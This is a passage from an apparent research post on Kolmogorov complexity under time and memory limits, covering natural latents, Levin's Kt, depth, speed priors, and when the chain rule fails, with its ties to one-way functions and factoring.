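Suppose now that Λ′ contained 50 bits of information that Λ lacks, and that for someone who has Λ, each drink takes another 600 bits to describe. The mediation condition means that describing both takes 1,200. But both drinks determine Λ′, so we could write down its 50 missing bits once and save 50 bits on each drink. The total would be 50 + 550 + 550 = 1,150 bits, which is less than the minimum. So Λ′ can't contain 50 missing bits, or any number much larger than the errors. In symbols,

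K(x₁|Λ,Λ′) ≈ K(x₁|Λ) − K(Λ′|Λ),

and likewise for x₂. We save K(Λ′|Λ) twice and pay for it once, which is possible only if it is about zero. Each saving uses the hard side of the chain rule again, because the new description of the drink has to start from Λ′.

In the bar example, suppose first that vodka is the only drink. The customer and the bartender each find a natural latent over the glasses they can see, and by the theorem, the two latents are isomorphic. The bartender pours a new glass by combining his latent with fresh random detail. It looks to the customer like another glass of the same kind.

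With several kinds of drink, the customer and bartender also have to sort the glasses the same way. Otherwise the customer might ask for a blue drink, and a bartender who sorts by alcohol content might bring a pink one of the same strength. The post assumes that drinks of the same kind share a natural latent and that drinks of different kinds share nothing. Of eight drinks, numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 might be one kind, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third. Only one sorting is then possible, because any two drinks that share something must go in the same group.

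Real drinks all come in glasses, and gin has a good deal in common with vodka. The post handles this overlap by letting both inductors take their shared background knowledge as given, so that only information beyond it counts. That may be reasonable for two people who drink at the same bar, but it assumes that they already agree about a great deal. It also assumes that they divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". As in the probabilistic case, a given set of strings is not guaranteed to have a natural latent.

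### What counts as a function

In the probabilistic theorem, a function only has to pair each value of Bob's latent with one value of Alice's. If Bob's latent is 300 bits long, the function could be a table with 2^300 unrelated entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof involves no search, but it also doesn't provide a practical way to look up an entry.

The version for programs gives a stronger guarantee, that a short program can do the translating. The hard side of the chain rule provides that program, but by exhaustive search. If the customer's latent is a scrambled form of the bartender's, the program might have to try every candidate in turn to unscramble it, and the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

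## Which models count as best compressors once time or memory is limited?

The guarantees about combining and translating programs apply only to models close to the shortest possible length. Limiting the models' running time or memory can change that length and which models come close to it.

### Deadlines, charges for time and memory limits

Under Kolmogorov's K^t, only programs that finish within t steps count, and finishing earlier gives a program no advantage.

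Leonid Levin's measure has no deadline and adds a charge for time instead. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p,x),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

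Because Kt uses the logarithm of running time, it corresponds to a simple search method. We run all programs in phases, and in phase i we give each program p a total of 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program prints x in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the search takes roughly 2^Kt(x) steps to produce x.

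For memory, the corresponding measure is

C^s(x) = the smallest |p| among programs that print x using at most s cells of memory.

Bauwens and colleagues don't count the tapes that hold the program and its output as memory, because otherwise no program limited to s bits of memory could print a string longer than s bits. Their measure sets no separate limit on running time, but the memory limit still bounds it. A machine with s bits of memory has only about 2^s possible states, and if it returns to one without having read anything new, it will repeat itself forever. The bound still allows very long runs, since 100 bits of memory are enough to count to 2^100.

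Suppose program A has 1,000 bits and takes 2^60 steps to print some data, while program B has 1,040 bits and takes 2^10 steps. Each step handles 64 bits, as on an ordinary processor, so 2^10 steps are enough to read B's code. At a billion steps a second, A takes about 37 years and B takes about a microsecond.

| Measure | A | B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 1,000 | 1,040 | A |
| Kt | 1,060 | 1,050 | B |
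| K^t with a deadline of 2^30 steps | too slow | 1,040 | B |
| C^s with a few thousand cells | 1,000 | 1,040 | A |

The deadline of 2^30 steps is about one second. The last row assumes that A spends its 37 years testing candidates one at a time, so it only has to store the current candidate and a few counters. If A took 2^50 steps (about 13 days) instead of 37 years, the two programs would tie under Kt.

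Kt limits running time less strictly when the data are large. If A and B each had ten million more bits, the 60 bits that Kt adds for A's running time would fall within the logarithmic errors, although A would still take 37 years. In general, Kt adds only a logarithmic number of bits for a program whose running time is polynomial in the size of the data, so it barely distinguishes that program from one that finishes at once, whereas a deadline can distinguish them.

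The number of steps a program takes depends on the machine, which is a weakness of time limits. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, note that moving a program from a machine with several tapes to one with a single tape can square its running time. At a billion steps per second, a program that takes 2^30 steps, or about a second, on the first machine could take 2^60 steps, or about 37 years, on the second. Theorists therefore usually ask only whether a program runs in polynomial time, without fixing the polynomial. Memory limits are less sensitive to the choice of machine, and Bauwens and colleagues find that they change by only a logarithmic amount from one such machine to another.

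### Data that are short to describe but slow to produce

For any deadline, some strings have short programs, but none of those programs finish in time. For example, let z be the first 1,000-bit string that no program shorter than 1,000 bits prints within 2^30 steps. Such a string exists because there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits and fewer than 2^1000 shorter programs.

A program that finds z by following its definition might be 300 bits long, but it has to try nearly 2^1000 programs for up to a second each. Under the deadline, the best model of z contains a copy of z and prints it, which takes slightly more than 1,000 bits. So z is highly regular as measured by K but looks random as measured by K^t.

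Copying also has the lower Kt, a little over 1,000, compared with at least about 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 for the search. A memory limit can favour the search instead. A program that runs for 2^30 single-bit steps can use at most 2^30 bits of memory, or an eighth of a gigabyte, and the search can reuse the same memory for each program it tries. With a gigabyte available, C^s(z) is therefore about 300.

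Finzi and colleagues give an example of more practical interest than z. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. If the random choices in training came from a known seed, a short program could therefore print the finished network by repeating the whole training run, and the network would contain very little information as measured by K. But repeating the run would take far longer than a second, so someone who needs the network that quickly would have to store it.

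### Logical depth and computational depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the work that has gone into an object. One of his examples is a table of the positions of the Moon and planets on every day for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but its owner doesn't have to recalculate the daily positions.

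Vereshchagin and Shen trace how Bennett arrived at his definition of depth. He first considered the running time of the shortest program, but a slight change of programming language can make a different program the shortest. He then considered the shortest running time among all programs within s bits of the minimum length. Suppose A is the shortest program for its data and takes 2^60 steps, while B, the only serious alternative, takes 2^10 steps and is more than 30 but at most 50 bits longer. The data then have a depth of 2^60 steps if we allow 30 bits of slack, and 2^10 steps if we allow 50.

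Bennett's final definition measures a string's depth by the running time of the fastest program that prints it and can't be shortened by s bits or more. A program that copies z is fast, but we can shorten it by about 700 bits by replacing the copy with the recipe, so it doesn't qualify and z is deep. A record of coin flips is shallow because we can't shorten the program that copies it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because its shortest program is fast.

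Computational depth fixes a time limit t and measures how many more bits the shortest program for x needs if it must finish within that limit, K^t(x) − K(x). With a limit of 2^30 steps, this depth is 40 bits for the data that A and B print and about 700 bits for z.

The earlier results still hold under a deadline if this difference is small. Suppose the data have a computational depth of d bits, and a two-stage model meets the deadline and is within ε bits of K^t. The model is then within ε + d bits of K. If d is small, it is still a best compressor in the original sense, so Wentworth's argument applies to any two such models and gives a combined program at most about 2ε + 2d bits too long. The argument doesn't limit how long that program takes to run.

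The guarantee is useless for data as deep as z. Two fast models would each be about 700 bits longer than the 300-bit minimum, so the combined program could be 1,400 bits too long, which is longer than a program that contains a literal copy of z.

### Data whose short program is fast but hard to find

The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow. In the earlier example, a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. If the generator's code has 2,000 bits, the code and seed together form a model of about 2,300 bits that runs in a fraction of a second. This model is close to the shortest under K and Kt, under any reasonable deadline, and under any memory limit large enough to run the generator.

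But nobody who sees only the output is likely to find this model. Two scientists who study the million bits will both conclude that the bits are coin flips and write them down in full. Their models are each nearly a million bits too long, so neither is a best compressor by any of the four measures, and a theorem about best compressors does not apply to either.

Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into two parts, based on what an observer with limited time can predict. Time-bounded entropy is the part the observer can't predict, and epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data under the computational limits. By these definitions, a strong generator's output is almost pure noise, which is how the two scientists treat it.

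This seems closer to what we need for comparing models that people or machines have learned from data. However, a guarantee based on such a measure would cover the best models that a limited observer can use rather than the best models that exist, which may be much shorter.

### A person as physics or as an agent

In Wentworth's example of two models of a person, any realistic time limit rules out the quantum-field model. A human body has nearly 10^28 atoms. A computer that makes a billion billion steps a second would need about 300 years to take one step for each atom, and the simulation has to go through all of them again for every instant it covers. A realistic memory limit also rules out the model, because the simulation has to keep track of all the atoms.

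The answer under Kt is less certain. If the simulation took 10^60 steps, Kt would add only about 200 bits, which is negligible next to ten million bits of observations. But the known general methods for simulating quantum systems exactly on an ordinary computer need exponentially more steps as the number of particles grows. With 10^28 particles, Kt could add roughly 10^28 bits, far too many for the physics model to compress the observations.

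A fast program could print the physics library, though not run the full simulation, because the slow part is applying the library to the person. But Wentworth's premise also requires the library to save as many bits as it takes up. If no program can use the library to predict anything before the deadline, a million-bit library saves no more bits than a million bits of noise would.

Only the agent model remains, so there is no second model to combine it with. A coarser kind of physics might qualify as a second model. Simple mechanics can quickly predict how an arm swings or how long a dropped cup takes to fall, and if it saves as many bits as it takes to write down, a near-shortest program could start with it. But its concepts would be limbs, weights and levers, which have much more in common with the agent model than quantum fields do.

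Finzi and colleagues make a related point about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. An observer with unlimited time can just apply the rule, but one with less time has to learn which objects appear on the grid and how they behave. The best-known object, the glider, is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four generations. We can therefore find where a lone glider will be after four million generations by moving it a million cells diagonally, instead of applying the rule four million times.

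The rule doesn't mention gliders, so here a tight enough time limit favours a longer model with more concepts. On a 100 by 100 grid, 1,000 generations take ten million cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. With a one-second deadline, the rule is still the better model, and the model with gliders is a best compressor only if describing the objects adds very few bits.

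### The speed prior

A prior assigns probabilities to possible data before we have seen any. Solomonoff's prior gives each program a weight of 2^(−|p|) and adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, however slow they are. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the speed prior as a computable alternative in which slow programs count for less. Filan and colleagues compare it with a variant of their own, which divides each program's weight by its running time:

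S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x) over programs that print x.

Under this variant, B has a weight of 2^(−1,050) and A has 2^(−1,060), so B counts about a thousand times as much. Filan and colleagues prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. The string z has a probability of at least about 2^(−300) under Solomonoff's prior, but under this variant it is roughly as unlikely as one particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips.

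Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original speed prior is equal, up to a constant factor, to the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x). Program length counts twice because each extra bit halves both the chance of drawing the program and the time it gets in each phase of the search. A then has a weight of 2^(−2,060) and B only 2^(−2,090), so the prior favours A, which takes 37 years, by a factor of about a billion. *The New AI* describes this prior as resting on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest, which is misleading for a fixed amount of data.

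Both priors do favour faster programs in the long run. Suppose two programs print the same endless sequence, and the ratio of the slower one's running time to the faster one's keeps growing. Their lengths stay fixed, so the slower program's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives the corresponding result that, as the observed sequence grows, only continuations with fast programs remain probable.

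Both versions of the prior favor fast programs, but neither can itself be computed in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues' methods compute Schmidhuber's version in exponential time and their own, S_Kt, in doubly exponential time. If a deterministic process produces the data in polynomial time, a predictor that uses S_Kt is guaranteed to make only a logarithmic number of mistakes. When used to compare models, both priors give slower models less weight but don't exclude them.

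### With a memory limit, every string has a good explanation

Algorithmic statistics, a branch of the theory that Kolmogorov began, studies a narrower kind of two-stage model. The first stage describes a finite set of strings that contains the data, and the second gives the position of the data in that set. A set is a good explanation if it has a very short description and the data are a typical member of it. For 1,000 coin flips, the set of all 1,000-bit strings is a good explanation.

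Even with unlimited computation, some strings have no good explanation. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a random process has only a negligible chance of producing one, and they consider whether any occur in the real world a philosophical question. These strings are also extremely deep, meaning that any program that produces one is either many bits longer than the shortest such program or takes so long to run that Vereshchagin and Shen measure the time in busy beaver numbers, the largest numbers that programs of a given length can print.

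In *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms*, Milovanov (2018) shows that no such strings exist when programs may use only a polynomial amount of memory. The paper measures a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that recognises it, meaning one that answers yes for that string and no for every other. This differs little from the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because with slightly more memory we can find the string by running the recognising program on every string of the right length.

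To prove this, suppose the shortest program that recognises x within the memory limit has 300 bits. Take the set of all strings that some program of at most 300 bits recognises within the same limit. There are fewer than 2^301 such programs, so the set has fewer than 2^301 members, and x's position in it takes about 300 bits. The description of the set is tiny because it needs only the number 300 and the memory limit. Together, the description and the position are hardly longer than the original program.

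To use this set, we need to tell whether a string belongs to it. If memory is unlimited, we might wait forever for a program that never halts. A memory limit lets us stop any program that exceeds it or runs for more steps than it has possible states.

This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the explanation only identifies x as one of the strings that need about 300 bits. Every other string of the same complexity gets the same explanation, and Milovanov concludes that the theory becomes trivial if any set can be an explanation. It becomes more interesting when we restrict the sets. Suppose an explanation may only fix how the string begins, and the data are 1,000 coin flips followed by 1,000 zeros. If we fix only a few bits, the zeros remain an enormous coincidence. If we fix all 2,000, the explanation has to include the coin flips and is no longer short, and no number in between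 gives a good explanation either.

Wentworth's models avoid the original difficulty in a different way, since their second stage can be any program. So Milovanov's result doesn't add new models to combine. It does show that a memory limit can simplify the theory, although polynomial memory still allows exponential running time.

### Measures of simplicity that we can calculate

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* acknowledges that everything in it is uncomputable. No program can calculate K for every string, because some candidate programs never halt and we can't always tell which. K^t and C^s avoid this problem because we can stop each candidate when it reaches the limit.

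Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for any computable measure that never falls below K, we can choose a computable deadline, depending only on the length of the string, that makes K^t at least as low. One such measure is the size of a file after compression with a standard program, plus the size of the decompressor. A new measure of this kind may be more convenient than K^t, but K^t with a suitable deadline can detect any regularity that the new measure detects.

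Calculating K^t by running every program of up to 1,000 bits is infeasible, and there is probably no fast method. Given a million bits, a fast method would return about 2,300 for the output of the generator described above, but almost certainly about a million for coin flips. It would therefore tell the two apart, which by definition no fast test can do for a secure generator. Even a fast method that only roughly approximated K^t would tell them apart. So if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, any efficiently computable measure of simplicity must fail to detect some programs that are both short and fast.

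A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* said they had invented efficiently computable counterparts of K, unpublished at the time, and wondered whether any of the post's results would carry over to them. The post's theorem relies on the chain rule for K, so extending it to the reviewer's measures would require a chain rule for those measures or a different proof.

A research proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, aims to build on Vanessa Kosoy's work on "frugal compositional languages" and calls for a more informative measure of simplicity than K. K is uncomputable and, according to the proposal, doesn't properly order hypotheses that are close together. The two ways of printing square numbers are an example. A measure without this fault could help with translation, where the error from the choice of programming language may be larger than the concept in question.

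Even a fast compressor that came close to K^t would not by itself give us a fast way to learn. To turn code lengths into probabilities, we give each string a weight that halves with every extra bit, then divide by the total. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out that calculating the total may require going through exponentially many strings. If we only want to predict an answer y to a question x, and there are few possible answers, we can add up their weights directly. But we then need the length of y given x, and the compressor gives only the lengths of whole strings. We could instead measure how much longer the description of x becomes when we append y. Without a time limit, this increase is about K(y|x), by the chain rule.

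## Does the chain rule hold when memory or time is limited?

Both guarantees rely on the hard side of the chain rule, K(x) + K(y|x) ≤ K(x,y) up to a logarithmic term. Wentworth's argument uses it twice to combine two models, and the translation theorem for programs uses it several times. The inequality holds almost unchanged under a memory limit but probably fails under a realistic time limit, though nobody has proved that it fails for deadlines.

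### Why the hard side needs a search

Suppose a town directory lists 1,024 residents, so 10 bits can identify any one of them. We want to identify a resident in two steps, first the surname and then the person with that surname. If 64 residents share the surname, at most 16 surnames can be that common, so 4 bits identify the surname and 6 more identify the person. If only one resident has the surname, identifying the surname may take 10 bits, but identifying the person then takes no more. The total is 10 bits either way.

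*Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited* (Lee and Romashchenko, 2005) sets out the proof of the hard side in half a page. Suppose the shortest program for x and y together has 1,000 bits. As before, a partner of x is any string that some program of at most 1,000 bits prints together with x. Suppose x has about 2^600 partners. Someone who has x can list them, and the position of y in that list takes about 600 bits. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of at most 1,000 bits, so fewer than 2^401 strings can have 2^600 partners or more. The position of x in a list of those strings therefore takes about 401 bits. The two positions together take about 1,001 bits, plus a few more to record the numbers 1,000 and 600. If x had only 2^100 partners, y would take about 100 bits and x about 901, which gives the same total.

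We list the partners of x by running every program of up to 1,000 bits in parallel and adding a string whenever a program prints it together with x. We can never be sure the list is complete, because some programs may still be running, but we can stop once the list reaches the position we want. To find x itself, we keep such a list for every string at once and note each string whose list reaches 2^600 partners.

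This is an exhaustive search. Nothing in x, or in the stored position, indicates which of the 2^1001 programs are worth running.

### With limited memory, the search still works

As it stands, the proof also uses far too much memory. It keeps a list of the strings it has found to avoid counting any twice, and that list can have 2^600 entries.

With a memory limit, we don't need the list, because we can check whether a given pair has a program of at most 1,000 bits. We run each program in turn until it finishes, exceeds the limit or starts repeating itself. To find y, we go through all possible strings in alphabetical order and add one to a counter whenever a string is a partner of x. The string that brings the counter to the stored position is y. This needs enough memory for one candidate string, one program, that program's working memory and a counter, and the next candidate can reuse the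 same memory. To find x, we count the partners of each candidate x the same way, one candidate at a time.

The difficulty is detecting when a program has started to repeat itself. Luc Longpré, who proved the first memory-limited version of the chain rule in his 1986 doctoral thesis, counted steps, because a program that takes more steps than it has possible states must be in a loop. But for a program that uses s bits of memory, the counter must go up to 2^s, which takes another s bits and doubles the memory.

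Bauwens and colleagues avoid the counter with a trick that Michael Sipser published in 1980. We start from the state in which the program halts and work backwards, first to the states that lead there in one step, then to the states that lead to those, and so on. These states form a tree. They can't contain a loop, because every state has only one successor and the halting state has none. We can explore a tree by remembering only where we are and which way we are going. If we come across the program's starting state, the program halts. The theorem is

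C^s′(x) + C^s′(y|x) ≤ C^s(x,y) + a logarithmic term.

The logarithmic term is at most a constant times log C^s(x,y), and the new limit s′ exceeds s by at most a constant times the combined length of the two strings. For example, if x and y are a megabyte each and their joint program uses a gigabyte of memory, the separate programs need a gigabyte plus a fixed multiple of two megabytes, while Longpré's version would need about two gigabytes.

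Doubling the memory once hardly matters, but if each use of the rule doubled it, ten uses would multiply it by about a thousand. Bauwens and colleagues need to apply the rule many times to prove their main result, that every linear inequality for entropies has a counterpart for programs with limited memory. A simple example is H(X,Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y). Researchers already knew that K obeys the same linear inequalities as entropy, up to logarithmic terms.

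Proofs of these inequalities often add several simpler ones and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. With memory limits the terms may not cancel, because one side has C^s′(x) and the other has C^s(x), which can be larger. Bauwens and colleagues therefore raise the limit in steps. For strings of n bits, each complexity starts at no more than about n (or a small multiple of n for several strings together), and it cannot rise as memory grows. So within O(n) steps there must be one where no complexity changes, and the terms cancel at that step. Each step adds O(n) bits of memory, so the total is s + O(n²). If each step doubled the memory instead, the total would grow exponentially.

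### What this means for combining and translating

Both guarantees are inequalities of this kind. The combining guarantee is that the combined model's excess length is at most the sum of the two original models' excess lengths. The translation guarantee is Wentworth and Lorell's bound on H(Λ′|Λ), with program lengths in place of entropies. So for any strings and any memory limit s, each guarantee holds at some limit between s and s + O(n²), up to logarithmic terms.

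The models have to be nearly the shortest at that limit as well as at s. For example, the length of the shortest model for the string z from the previous section drops from about 1,000 bits to about 300 once there is enough memory for the search. Two models that were best compressors just before the drop are both about 700 bits too long just after it. Large drops can't happen often, since the length can't fall below zero, but the proof gives no way to calculate where they occur.

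The memory needed can also be large. For strings of ten million bits, n² bits is about 12 terabytes, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Following Wentworth's steps directly needs only s + O(n) bits of memory, but then any drop in the shortest length between memory limits s and s + O(n) is added to the error up to three times.

None of this limits the running time. The search for y in the example could fit in a laptop's memory, but it may test 2^1001 programs for every candidate string, and each test can take about 2^s steps.

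A rule that fails with unlimited computation can hold when memory is limited. In *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*, Bauwens and Marchenko (2025) divide the work of describing a string between two programs. One predicts each even-numbered bit from the odd-numbered bits before it, and the other predicts the odd-numbered bits from the even ones. With unlimited computation, the combined length of these two programs exceeds the string's complexity, which is the length of the shortest single program that outputs it, by about 0.415 bits per bit for some strings. If the single program has a memory limit of s and the two predictors are allowed about 6n bits more, where n is the length of the string, the excess is only logarithmic in s and n. The proof works because memory-limited complexity, unlike K, is computable.

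### One-way functions and the reversal of order

Lee and Romashchenko note that the original proof also works for programs that may take exponential time, because the search then finishes within the time limit. The difficulty starts with polynomial time limits, which a real computer might meet.

A one-way function f is fast to compute but hard to invert. *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity*, by Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira, defines this formally. The function f must be computable in polynomial time. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly a randomized one, is given f(x) for a random n-bit input x. The probability that it finds an input that f maps to f(x) must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible only if one-way functions exist,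 so most cryptographers assume they do.

If they do, the chain rule fails for K^t, the measure with a time limit. Oliveira (2026), in *Asymmetry of Information, Cryptography, and Complexity Lower Bounds*, gives the argument for the simple case in which f is a permutation, so that every string is the output for exactly one input. If x is a random 1,000-bit string and y = f(x), a program that contains x and computes f prints both strings quickly, so K^t(x,y) is about 1,000 bits.

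Describing y first also takes about 1,000 bits, because y is just as random as x. If the rule held, describing x given y would take almost no extra bits, so a very short, fast program would compute x from y. We could then invert f by running every very short program on y, stopping each one at the deadline, and applying f to its output to check whether the result is y. If the rule held to within 40 bits, there would be about two trillion programs to try. If it held to within c log n bits for some constant c, there would be about n^c programs, which is polynomial in n, so f would not be one-way.

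Most functions send several inputs to the same output, and then the argument needs one more step. Suppose 2^50 inputs lead to y. The chain rule would then give each typical input its own fast program of about 50 bits. Trying all programs of that length would take too long, but any input that leads to y will do. A random program of that length has a fair chance of printing one, because the number of programs that do so is close to the total number of programs of that length.

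The size of the error therefore matters as much as whether the rule holds. If inverting f takes about 2^e steps, the error must be about e bits minus the logarithm of the deadline. Wentworth's argument for combining models relies on this change of order, so it fails under a deadline unless something else makes up for the missing step.

### Two primes and their product

Multiplying large primes is the most familiar candidate for a one-way function. Let p and q be random primes of 1,024 bits each, and let N be their product, which has about 2,048 bits. Each prime takes about 1,000 bits to describe, slightly fewer than its full length because most numbers aren't prime.

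Once we have described the primes, describing their product N takes very few extra bits, since a program only has to multiply them. Describing the primes after N takes so few bits only when time is unlimited, because a tiny program can then try every possible divisor.

When time is limited, the best known method for finding p from N needs a hint of about 510 bits. The cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who has N and the top half of the bits of p can quickly calculate the rest. The best general factoring method would take about 2^112 steps on a number of this size, by the usual estimate, and under Levin's measure Kt that running time adds only about 110 bits.

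| Measure | p and q | N | p and q, given N | Total if N comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Kt | 2,000 | 2,000 | 110 | 2,110 |
| K^t with a deadline of 2^40 steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | at most 510 | at most 2,510 |

These are round numbers that leave out the fixed length of the code and the logarithms of short running times. The deadline of 2^40 steps is about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second.

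The true figure in the last row could be well below 510. If it were 60, we could factor N by running all programs of up to 60 bits for 2^40 steps each, which takes about 2^101 steps and beats the best known method. So if nobody can do better than 2^112 steps, the primes must take at least about 70 bits given N, and the chain rule fails for this pair by somewhere between about 70 and 510 bits. Lee and Romashchenko point out more generally that factoring takes far fewer steps than trying every possibility, so even if factoring is hard, the rule might still hold with an error much larger than the logarithm of the strings' length but much smaller than the length itself.

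This example works only if factoring remains hard. In September 2026, the public record for factoring a product of two large primes rose to 896 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the standard formula for the best general method. A large quantum computer could factor such a number quickly, so the example would fail for programs that run on one.

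### Deadlines: everything depends on unproved assumptions

Longpré and Sarah Mocas (1993) and Longpré and Osamu Watanabe (1995) were the first to link the chain rule under a deadline to one-way functions. They proved, according to Lee and Romashchenko, that if one-way functions exist, the polynomial-time rule fails for any error of O(log n). Longpré and Watanabe also proved that the rule holds if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In this version of the rule, the programs for the separate strings may have a longer, but still polynomial, deadline than the program for the pair.

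The two results explain why nobody has settled whether the rule holds for K^t. A proof that it fails would also prove that P ≠ NP, and a proof that it holds would show that one-way functions don't exist, which would make most of modern cryptography breakable.

In *A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy*, Goldberg and Kabanets later derived the chain rule from a weaker assumption. They assume that NP problems are easy on average, meaning that fast algorithms need to solve only typical cases.

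Longpré and Mocas also asked whether a failure of the rule would imply that one-way functions exist. *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does if the rule fails often enough. One-way functions exist if and only if some fast random process has probability at least 1/p, for some polynomial p, of producing a pair that breaks the rule by more than log t bits, where t is the time limit. If f is a one-way function, one such process picks a random x and outputs x and f(x).

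The measure pK^t differs slightly from K^t because it lets all programs read the same public string of random bits. Under a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, the two measures differ by at most O(log n) bits, up to a polynomial change in the time limit.

The converse holds because, without one-way functions, time limits hardly matter for typical strings. If a fast random process produced a string, some fast program for it is usually almost as short as its shortest program of any kind. The chain rule for K then carries over to K^t for most pairs. The 2023 paper proves a version of this for programs that use their own private random bits, but only with quasi-polynomial time limits, which grow slightly faster than any polynomial. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024) improves this to polynomial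 time limits.

So the time-bounded chain rule holds on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. In the worst case, a few bad pairs are enough to break the rule, and nobody has found an assumption exactly equivalent to that version of the rule for K^t.

A program that prints both x and y can print either one alone with a trivial change, so K^t(x) and K^t(y|x) are each at most about K^t(x,y). Their sum therefore exceeds K^t(x,y) by at most a factor of about two, which limits how badly the chain rule can fail. Lee and Romashchenko ask whether this factor can be reduced.

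### Levin's measure: the rule fails without any assumption

Results about K^t do not carry over to Kt, or vice versa, despite the similar names. Detlef Ronneburger proved in his 2004 doctoral thesis that the chain rule fails for Kt, and his proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues sketch his idea in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026). Let x be the alphabetically first 1,000-bit string with Kt(x) above 500, and let y be the first with Kt(y|x) above 500. Describing the two strings separately takes more than 1,000 bits. But a short program can find x by brute force. For each length j up to 500, it runs all 2^j programs of that length for 2^(500−j) steps each, then picks the first 1,000-bit string that none of them printed. This takes about 500 × 2^500 steps, or about 2^509. The program then finds y in the same way, with x as an extra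 input.

The second search doubles the running time, which adds one bit to Kt. So the pair takes only about 510 bits plus the length of the short program, roughly half the sum of the separate descriptions. With ten strings chosen this way, the separate descriptions would take more than 5,000 bits, while the joint description would hardly grow.

This failure has a different cause from the one that one-way functions produce. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so describing the strings one at a time counts a long search twice, even though running two searches in a row adds hardly more to Kt than running one. K^t sets a deadline instead, and a program that takes 2^509 steps misses any realistic deadline, so Ronneburger's pair isn't a counterexample to the rule for K^t. The failure for Kt is proportional to the length of the strings, which is as large as it could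 be, but it concerns strings that no one will ever compute.

### Programs that use random numbers

A cryptographic attacker may use randomness, so researchers also wanted to know about randomized programs. The measure rKt is like Kt, except that the program may use random bits and must print x with probability at least 2/3.

Ronneburger's proof doesn't work here, because the search has to find the same x every time. If a program prints a string with probability very close to 2/3, a randomized search will count that program as successful on some runs and not on others, so different runs will end with different strings.

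In February 2026, Hu, Manor and Oliveira gave another proof that the chain rule fails for rKt, in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*. They show that if the rule held with a small error, we could estimate rKt much faster than is possible. Oliveira illustrates this with a string of 1,000 bits. Estimating its complexity by brute force takes around 2^1000 steps. If the chain rule held, we could cut the string in half and add the complexity of the first half to that of the second half given the first. Estimating each of these takes only about 2^500 steps.

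Further cuts would save more time, but each use of the rule adds its error to the total. Kabanets and Kolokolova cut the string into many short blocks, so their total error is large. Hu and colleagues use the rule only about log n times. If the rule's error were at most a power of log n, their method would give a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm that estimates rKt to within some power of log n. Oliveira proved in 2019 that no such algorithm exists.

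The rule therefore fails, and again the proof needs no unproved assumption. For every constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n at which some pair of n-bit strings violates the rule by more than (log n)^c bits. Hu and colleagues prove the same for pKt, in which programs share a public random string.

The proved failure is much smaller than Ronneburger's. For strings of a million bits, log n is about 20, so its cube is about 8,000 bits, less than 1 percent of the length. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a million is one of the lengths at which the rule fails. The rule might still hold for rKt with an error of, say, √n. Hu and colleagues show that it holds with an error of about e bits exactly when a randomized algorithm can estimate rKt to within about e bits in roughly 2^e steps. Ruling out a larger error therefore requires proving that estimating rKt is harder than we now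 know. They do prove a failure proportional to n for a stronger rule, in which every description may also use a third string of any length.

Hu and colleagues also come close to proving that one-way functions exist. For every constant C, they construct a polynomial-time random process that, at infinitely many lengths n, produces pairs violating the chain rule by at least C log n bits with probability at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p. But a larger C needs a slower process. Proving that one-way functions exist would require a single polynomial-time process whose violation eventually exceeds every multiple of log n.

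### Programs that guess

The factoring example doesn't break the chain rule if programs only have to recognise a string, not print it. Given N, a short, fast program can recognise the smaller prime p by checking that it divides N, is greater than 1 and is at most the square root of N. Recognising a string and printing it differ little under a memory limit, because a program can try every candidate until it recognises the right one, but a program with a deadline doesn't have time for that search.

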